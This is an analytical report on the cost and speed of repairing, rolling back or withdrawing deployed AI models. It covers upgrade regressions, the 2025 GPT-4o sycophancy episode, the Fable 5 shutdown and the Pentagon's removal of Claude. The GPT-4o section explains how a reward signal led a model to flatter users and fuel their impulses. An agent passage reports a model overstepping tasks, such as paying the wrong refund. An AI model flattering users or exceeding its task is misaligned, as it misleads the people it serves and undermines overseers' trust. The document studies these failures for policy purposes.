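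Yu and colleagues found a wider range. With the simple prompt, the move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of grades from right to wrong, and the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini did so for 28.0%. Yu and colleagues at one point describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but it must be a share of all grades, because accuracy fell by about 21 points. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong roughly half of the grades that its predecessor had got right. Going back to an older model can also introduce errors. The upgrade from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of grades from right to wrong, and reversing it did so for 21.8%, so a deployer who has come to rely on a newer model cannot assume that a rollback is harmless.

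For agents, the evidence comes from Toloka, a company that sells AI evaluations. Its *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compared models on 711 simulated office tasks, with five attempts at each. GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.5 on most public tests, but its versions scored 3.7 to 8.7 points lower on these tasks. In 123 comparisons, GPT-5.5 completed a task at least four times out of five and GPT-5.6 completed it at most once. The reverse happened in 30. The new model often did too much, for example by opening a duplicate support ticket. In one case it correctly calculated a refund of $662 and then paid $697. Toloka tested the models months apart and could not rule out hidden changes to OpenAI's service in the meantime.

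It would help deployers to predict which cases will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several warning signs on small open-weight models, such as low confidence and a large shift in the probabilities of different answers. Some signs worked on particular tasks, but none worked on all. They suggest sending risky cases back to the old model, which is possible only while the old model is available.

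### A repair that raises the average and the bill

Let *a* be the share of cases a model gets right before a repair, *b* the share of those that the repair breaks, and *g* the share of wrong cases that it fixes. The new accuracy is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*g*

Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases (*a*), and a repair breaks 5% of those (*b*) and fixes 40% of the cases the model got wrong (*g*). Accuracy rises to 84%. Out of 1,000 cases, the repair fixes 80 and breaks 40.

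Suppose the insurance firm's retrained model behaves like this. Of the firm's 40 tools, ten had the original flaw and were already due for repair and verification. Each of the other 30 has ten cases that work today and must keep working. If breakages are independent, the chance that a tool loses at least one of them is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

About 12 tools that never had the flaw now need work. At $5,000 each, that costs $60,000 and occupies the firm's two engineers for six weeks. If the firm waits for every tool to pass before it switches to the new model, staff must read policies by hand for those six weeks, which costs another $24,000. The total then rises from $130,000 to $214,000, not counting the cost of running the extra tests.

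The result depends heavily on *b*. If the repair broke only 1% of working cases, about three more tools would need work and the total would be $151,000. The total would also be lower if the breakages clustered in a few tools. Because its model is open-weight, the firm could keep the 12 tools on the old version and run both versions, but a customer of a hosted model can do that only until the provider retires the old one.

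### Retirement dates and late repairs

Providers routinely retire old models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Google publishes the earliest date it may shut down an established model, and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews.

These retirements show how quickly deployers act when a fixed deadline forces them to change models. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a website where developers share code, for changes that moved an application off a retired model. The search found 3,933 changes involving models that providers had already shut down, and two people checked a wider sample by hand. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. Popular projects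 were as late as obscure ones. Projects were no more punctual at later retirements than at their first, though only 85 projects went through more than one.

A late change did not always mean an outage. The checkers classed 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs of a broken product and another 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage. Some of the applications were probably idle. Breakage was also not always obvious, as with a dog-breed identifier that hid the error and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

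Longer notice seems to help. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89% of the moves away from its models were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants, and only about one in seven moves was late. But that move required developers to rewrite code, which may have made them plan ahead. With about six months' notice, the share of late moves ranged from 59% to 97%, so the length of notice explains only part of the difference.

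Of the late changes, 9% came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. Changes would probably come more slowly for a misaligned model, because it keeps working, whereas a retired model stops working, which usually gives the deployer a reason to act.

### Is it cheap to swap one model for another?

Many developers would object that this exaggerates the difficulty. Newer models are usually better, and an abstraction layer, which is code between an application and its model, lets a developer change models in one place. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 performs better "with minimal changes to the underlying harness", meaning the software around the model. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes an agent whose makers can "simply swap out the model".

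There is good evidence on this side. On Toloka's tasks, all 11 of the other upgrades within a model family raised the score. Tursio's old prompts still passed 98% of its tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The changes that Kim found were also small in most cases, and AI coding assistants had helped write 43% of them:

| Type of application | Changes found | Median files changed | Median lines added |
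|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Looks up documents for the model | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuned applications need the most work because their fine-tuning does not carry over to a new base model. But nearly four-fifths of the changes involved applications that use only prompts, and for those applications the objection is largely right about editing.

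The data give less support to abstraction layers. Only 3% of the changes occurred in code that already had a layer. Of those, 70% were late, compared with 72% of the changes in code without one. Kim concludes that a layer makes the change smaller, yet the median change added 20 lines with a layer and eight without. Projects with layers are probably larger, so this comparison doesn't show whether a layer reduces the size of a change.

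Counting lines also leaves out testing. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned a set of tests, so many of these swaps probably took little work because nobody checked the results. In the remediation cost equation, an abstraction layer can lower *f*, the cost of repairing an integration, but not *v*, the cost of verifying it. Methods for such checks are also immature. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 works on auditing AI systems as a whole, and about two-thirds proposed a method without applying an existing one.

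*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint tested replacements for Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Three people graded 146 sample answers to find out how far Verint could trust automatic grading. Verint rejected two of the 11 candidate models because they could not reliably produce the required format, and others because they were slow or not clearly as accurate. The old prompt worked "surprisingly well" on the new models, and attempts to improve it brought no clear gain. But no candidate met every requirement, so Verint replaced one model with two and will have to test both at the next change. Such changes come about once a year and affect every product built on the retiring model.

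Tursio's experience suggests how a deployer can reduce the work of changing models. Each question to its product triggers an average of 33 requests to a model, so if a new model mishandled one request in a thousand, about 3% of questions would involve an error. Tursio rewrote its prompts until they passed all its tests on GPT-4.1, and built another 110 test questions from customers' real use. Tripathi and colleagues describe a procedure in which Tursio first runs these questions on each new model, then rewrites only the prompts for the tasks that fail.

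A deployer can also pass some of the work to a supplier. *Build or Adopt?* (2026) compares two ways of testing car software at Volvo. If Volvo builds its own agent software, it has to revise the prompts and control code for every new generation of models. If it uses a vendor's general-purpose agent, the vendor does most of that work, and Volvo maintains its own instructions and tools. The second approach is less work for Volvo but makes it dependent on another component that many companies share.

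## Changing or switching off a hosted model: GPT-4o in 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have each had to withdraw a hosted model, or a version of one, at short notice. In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Restoring the old version took about a day once the company had decided to do it. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within hours of a US government order, but the public waited 19 days to get Fable 5 back.

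### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that such a model may exploit quirks in the people who rate its answers, producing answers that only look better.

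OpenAI had trained the update by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the company scores them with several reward signals (whether they are correct, safe and liked by users), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

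An extra signal can change what a model learns. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total score, the frank answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.66. If it makes up only half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, and the model learns to flatter.

OpenAI's explanation changed within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. By 2 May it suspected a combination of changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI called this an "early assessment". If it is right, removing the thumbs-up signal alone might not have fixed the problem, and engineers would have had to test the changes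 in combination to find out.

### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic tests and safety checks, had its own experts try the model, and then gave it to a small number of users. The results of the automatic tests looked good. The safety checks that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

The trial with users was a form of staged release, which CrowdStrike had adopted after its 2024 outage. The trial failed because users liked the flaw. OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the problem. A larger trial judged the same way would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

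Some of the expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the numbers were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' warning was less clear than it seems in hindsight, since they were mostly worried about tone and style and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy.

### One day to restore, much longer to prevent

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, complaints and internal data had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the worst behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

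OpenAI took about two days after the rollout to recognise the flaw, some hours to make a temporary repair and one more day to complete the rollback. Three circumstances helped it act very fast. Users complained quickly. Most of them were people chatting, who had no code or parser to adapt. OpenAI also had an older version that it knew to be acceptable, which people had been using less than a week earlier. If a misaligned tendency had been present in every earlier version too, the company would have had no acceptable version to restore.

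The flaw still reached many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, by OpenAI's count. If each of them visited on only one day a week, and the visits were spread evenly across the week, more than 200 million people used it between Friday and Sunday. Many visited more often, though some will have used other models. The rollback could not reverse anything they did on GPT-4o's advice.

Preventing a repeat would take longer. OpenAI planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a release even when its metrics were good, and invite some users to try new versions early. It also promised to announce even small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI set no deadline for most of this work, and a test for sycophancy will not detect a different unwanted tendency.

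### When users want the old model back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained about losing a model whose warmth they valued, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite renewed protests.

The version users wanted back was not the faulty one from April, and loud complaints do not show how many people objected. But the episode shows that a provider can lose goodwill by replacing a model even when it considers the new one better. This is a particular problem for a flaw like sycophancy, because users who enjoy flattery will experience the repair as a loss. If the company measures success by their ratings, the repair will look like a mistake. Carmakers rarely have this problem when they replace airbags, since hardly any owners ask for the old inflator, though some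 ignore the recall letters.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's shutdown was involuntary. The company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. The government intervened after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

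| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and disables both |
| 14 June | More than a hundred technology executives ask the government to lift the ban |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
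| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to Anthropic's own services, and later to other companies' clouds |

The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models, wherever they lived, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It did not require Anthropic to switch the models off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. With verified records of its users' identities, Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving many American customers.

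The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the weakness was serious. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both this account and Anthropic's, which was that the finding was narrow and the government had overreacted. Anthropic later tested eight other models and found that all of them could reproduce the only attack demonstrated in the Amazon report. It also said that government researchers who had tested the old and new safeguards considered them extremely strong.

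Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and most of the public evidence comes from the company. But it named the models, so other people could check the result. If the result is correct, switching off Fable 5 did little to keep the ability from attackers, who could have used one of the other models.

The repair was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. It left the model itself unchanged, as windowing in the 1990s left two-digit years in stored data. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a deployer who built a coding tool on Fable 5 would in practice be running two models and have to test both.

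It is hard to tell how much of the 19 days went into training the classifier and how much into negotiation. Anthropic's managers spent much of June meeting officials in Washington, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* lists conditions that the company accepted: to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Whereas OpenAI could restore GPT-4o's old version whenever it chose, Anthropic needed the US government's consent, which is closer to recertification, the new approval that a regulated system needs after a change.

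### What the shutdown meant for customers

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few integrations can have depended on it, except those that switch automatically to a provider's newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, singles these out as a reason for concern. Although Anthropic spoke of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", chatbot users can pick another model from a menu.

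Security companies, which had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in software before attackers did, complained most. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), the executives objected that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that broad limits on foreign nationals would also slow repairs, because security teams employ many of them. For these customers, L (the harm and lost service during a repair) included flaws in other products that went unfixed for longer.

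A company that used Fable 5 only through its suppliers' software could also lose access to it. IANS Research's *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026) points out that five or six of a firm's software suppliers may rely on the same model, so a single suspension would affect all of their products. This is a security consultancy's warning, not a count of actual failures, but it matches what the surveys of AI suppliers suggest.

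Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every tool that could call the suspended models, directly or through a supplier. It told them to check model names and aliases, the rules that decide which model receives a request, and the settings for when a model is unavailable. Before moving work to another model, they should check that model against their internal policies, promises to customers, data-handling rules and any testing their industry requires. The firm also recommended recording when access ended and which model took over.

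This would have been a large task if Fable 5 had been on the market for a year. Suppose the hypothetical insurance firm had run its 40 tools on a hosted model that was shut down and restored in the same way. Verifying one tool on a replacement model takes an engineer two days, so the firm's two engineers can verify one tool a day. Even if no tool had needed a repair, they would have verified only 12 of the 40 in the 12 working days before the old model returned.

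### Options short of a shutdown

Providers have gentler tools than full withdrawal. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sort them into five groups:

| Option | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain people or groups, or keep access only for approved ones |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour, or the number of applications |
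| Limits on abilities | Filter dangerous answers, shorten the text a model can take in, stop customers from fine-tuning it |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or stop the model from operating other software |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve |

A provider can combine these measures. In one scenario, a company discovers that criminals and political groups are running large numbers of agents on its model. It reduces the number of requests each customer can send per hour, but exempts emergency services and energy companies it approved in advance. In another, attackers have learned to defeat the model's filters. The company considers keeping approved customers connected, but attackers could take over their accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

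Several of these options were used for Fable 5, in an unplanned order. The government wanted a limit on users, but Anthropic could only shut the models down. Access returned first for approved organisations and then for everyone, with a stricter filter. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a provider should prepare such steps before it needs them. It should establish who has authority to act, what would trigger each step, and which steps customers have accepted in their contracts. Some triggers could be automatic, because a failure may spread before managers can meet.

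O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models, because a provider could not enforce these limits on them.

They also expect providers to become more reluctant to shut models down. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. Hardly anyone had built anything on either model. A company that withdraws a model after a year may break its customers' products, which could endanger lives in some industries, and lose those customers to a less cautious competitor. Fable 5, like Galactica, was available for only three days, so we can learn little from its shutdown about how much harm withdrawing a model after a year would do.

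The main remedy O'Brien and colleagues propose is a fallback, which is whatever a deployer uses when the model is gone, such as an older model, simpler software or a person. A fallback reduces the harm of a shutdown, which makes it easier for a provider to order one early. Testing a second model for one tool at the insurance firm costs $2,000, and the firm would have to repeat the test about once a year as models change. If the firm expects a 5% chance per year of losing its main model, the fallback pays for itself when an outage would cost more than $40,000, or roughly $2,100 a day over 19 days. That may justify a fallback for the firm's most important tools but not for the rest.

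A fallback also has to be free of the original flaw. Opus 4.8 was the natural substitute for Fable 5, but it was one of the eight models that could reproduce the demonstration. When several models share a flaw, the safer fallback may be ordinary software or a person, though either is slower and usually more expensive.

### Export controls in place of a recall law

American law has no procedure for AI models comparable to a vehicle recall. An executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI gave the government no means to stop a release (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026), so ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export control law, which governs what technology American companies may send abroad.

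The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Officials have often sent them to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

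Lawyers disagree about whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The model's parameters are clearly technology, but customers receive only answers to their questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule under which potential access to technology is not enough to count as an export, and the department's earlier treatment of cloud computing as a service outside the controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

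The government's best reply is that a foreign company could distil the model through ordinary access, which may eventually give away the technology. The Harvard essay argues in response that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. Rozenshtein discusses another theory, that dangerous answers are themselves controlled technology. That might support a ban on certain answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole.

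Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which discusses the letter's text, is more sceptical. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a small group of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

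Even if the order was lawful, export control is an awkward substitute for a recall. It restricts access by nationality, but a sycophantic or misaligned model would be no safer with only American users. The order also cut off allied governments that were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence. Hoefer (2026) observes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that nobody has published a standard for when the government will act. It might restrict a model only if the model adds to what attackers can already do, or it might restrict any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence works only under the first approach. Hoefer sees a serious case for both, since a government that waits for proof of a new danger may act too late.

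The government also has informal influence. It asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Recall powers in Europe and bills in Congress

Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall any system they have reason to think breaks the Act's rules. National authorities can also order these steps. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers have moved to postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

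General-purpose models fall under separate rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model under Article 93, and to fine a provider that refuses. Recalling a hosted model would mean disabling it. These powers do not protect European deployers against an American order. In June, the Commission could only say that it was assessing what the Fable 5 directive meant for EU citizens.

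Anthropic objected to the order but supported a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. Members of Congress have since proposed several such laws. In July 2026, after a cyber incident involving an OpenAI model, House members presented a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft in September would have let the government block models, imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

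By early December three more detailed proposals had been made, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on releases by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

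Refusing to approve a model before release costs deployers far less than any other intervention, because nobody has built anything on the model yet. But a refusal would have stopped the GPT-4o update only if the approval process had covered changes to existing models, which OpenAI was making every few months, and if the evaluators had tested for sycophancy, which OpenAI's own tests did not measure.

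## Removing Claude from the Pentagon: seven months to replace one model

In 2026 the US Department of Defense removed Anthropic's model, Claude, from its systems because of a dispute over contract terms rather than a defect. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". The case is relevant to remediation because it shows how long a large institution needs to remove a model that its staff and suppliers have built into their work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months, and the removal took a little over seven.

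The department had no substitute ready. Claude was the only model on its classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), while OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok ran only on unclassified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks with Anthropic, later said that relying on a single model, from any company, had been a mistake.

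### Three deadlines in five weeks

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces a six-month phase-out |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, orders its removal within 180 days, by 2 September |
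| 2 April | Davies issues a nearly identical order, which moves the deadline to 29 September |
| 1 May | The department signs agreements with seven companies to put their models on classified networks |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own removal order |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90% of the classified work has moved |
| 5 October | The Pentagon confirms to the BBC that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

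Much of the time went into passing the instruction down. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes an Air Force order of less than one page that appeared 76 days after Davies's first order. The Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a formal notice on 9 July, though some had heard earlier. The notice gave them about three weeks to find and report every use of Anthropic's products, and until 1 September to remove them. In the remediation cost equation, this delay doesn't add to the engineering cost, but it gives L, the harm and lost service, more time to build up.

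iNews24, a South Korean news site, reported the Pentagon's confirmation of 5 October. It came 220 days after Hegseth's announcement, 39 days after the original deadline and six days after the last one. Michael had given the 90% figure to reporters 25 days earlier, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Tesla also updated 90% of its recalled cars within a few months, but two years later more than 1% were still waiting. The Pentagon may have finished its last tenth faster because it can give its own staff orders, which Tesla cannot do with car owners. It may also have counted less strictly. Michael's figure was a rough spoken estimate for classified systems only, and it did not cover contractors.

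### Had Maven already moved?

Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplies the military with Maven Smart System, a platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude for this kind of intelligence work at the start of October, including in operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*).

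Michael had an interest in presenting the migration as a success, and the BBC's sources were anonymous, so neither account is conclusive. Both could be partly true if Palantir had switched Maven to other models while some units kept running older workflows on Claude. The disagreement hardly affects the end date of the whole phase-out, but it matters more when counting repaired systems, because a product can count as migrated while some of its users still depend on the old model.

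### Minutes for the model, months for its surroundings

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, called software changes there "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Replacing the model itself does take minutes, but the seven-month timeline supports Kahn's account, which covers everything the department has to do before and after the replacement.

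First the department and its suppliers had to find out where they used Claude. Davies gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify by the deadline that they had complied. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer quoted in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026), thought most vendors would find it very hard to certify that Anthropic was absent from their entire supply chain. A contractor might struggle even to rule out open-source code from Anthropic.

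Hegseth at first barred contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but the department later limited the ban to work on defence contracts. Within days of the original ban, ten start-ups backed by the investor J2 Ventures had begun replacing Claude in their defence work without waiting for the details, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

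Maven needed the most rebuilding of any system that officials and contractors have described. Developers had made many of its prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a source told Air Force Times that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. In March, Reuters could not determine how long that would take. Staff elsewhere expected to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

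Kahn described most classified use of Claude as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to weapons. Such uses resemble the prompt-only applications on GitHub, where changing the model typically meant editing two files. If Kahn is right, Maven and a small number of heavy users accounted for most of the rebuilding.

Those users also had to learn where a new model goes wrong. People who have worked with Claude for months know which answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes, miss the different ones the new model made, and trust it too much at first. The department began testing alternatives with 25 "power users" at the start of March, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). A group that small can say which model it prefers but will probably not encounter a rare error.

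### How long recertification takes

A new model needs security approval before it can run on a military network. One contractor told Air Force Times that recertifying systems built on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

The Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI portal, in December 2025 with Gemini as the first model, and officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. Both arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By then they had cleared Impact Level 5, the department's standard for sensitive unclassified data. Contract talks and software development may account for part of the nine months.

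The classified migration went faster, despite stricter security requirements. Barely four months passed between the agreements of 1 May and Michael's 90% figure. OpenAI had announced a deal for classified networks in February, so some preparation may have started then. Maven was also already an approved platform, and changing the model inside it is a smaller step than certifying a new system, which was the case Saunders had in mind. The department may also have shortened its reviews. A hospital or bank that cannot waive its regulator's rules might not be able to move as quickly.

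### Users who did not want to stop

Many users thought Claude was the best model available and put off giving it up. A Pentagon technologist told Air Force Times that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. Other staff complied to protect their careers but considered the change wasteful.

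Unlike most people who wanted GPT-4o back in ChatGPT, the Pentagon's users had a practical reason to delay, because they might have to reverse the work. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to another provider and removing Claude in a way that would let them return to it.

The lawsuits left open the possibility that the courts would reinstate Claude, in which case an agency that had replaced it early would have paid for a second switch. In late August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. On 25 September, a Washington appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In October, 17 former national security officials urged the full court to rehear the case (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

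Davies's office could also grant a unit an exemption to keep using Claude for mission-critical work if no alternative existed and the unit submitted a plan for managing the risk. Turner expected a flurry of requests.

### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hegseth, February: phase-out within six months | Seven months and a week |
| Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, March: more than a month before the transition can start | Agreements with seven companies about six weeks later |
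| OpenAI, June: ChatGPT on GenAI.mil in early July | 31 August, about eight weeks late |
| Saunders: 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | About 90% of classified work moved within six and a half months |
| Michael, September: all classified work moved by the end of the month | Confirmed on 5 October |

Stanley's forecast comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), and OpenAI's comes from Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). Hegseth's six months was about a fifth too short, a small overrun for a government software project. Saunders's range looks too long, at least for changing a model within an existing platform. Outside forecasters likewise guessed too high for the year 2000 problem, while the organisations doing the work guessed too low.

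The department could probably have finished the technical work in less than seven months without the slow orders, the deliberate delay and the moving deadline. But the Pentagon confirmed only that it had stopped using Claude, and did not show that the replacements do the same work equally well.

### No published price

None of the officials and contractors quoted on the phase-out gave a figure for its cost. Saunders called the cost of replacing the models "substantial" and said the military was also losing productivity. None of the dollar amounts in the coverage measures the replacement cost. Anthropic's July 2025 defence contract was worth $200 million, and Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion. Anthropic puts its own lost business in the billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

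Lost working time may have been the largest cost. Staff who had used Claude to query large datasets sometimes went back to doing it by hand in Excel, and programmers lost access to Claude Code. If an eight-hour working day costs $1,000, the cost would be $7.5 million for every 1,000 people who lost an hour a day for 60 working days. Nobody has published how many people were affected, or for how long.

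One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the ban, because the official mainly blamed the portal's missing features, such as agents and access to email. But Michael claimed that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. A contractor had complained earlier that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These anecdotes concern different systems and versions, so the ban could have raised or lowered productivity in the long term.

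### If Claude had been defective

Some of the work would have been easier. Users who believed a model was giving them wrong intelligence would have had less reason to keep it, and there would have been no settlement to wait for. Anthropic could also have supplied a corrected version, which would have needed testing and approval, but developers could probably have kept most of their prompts and workflows.

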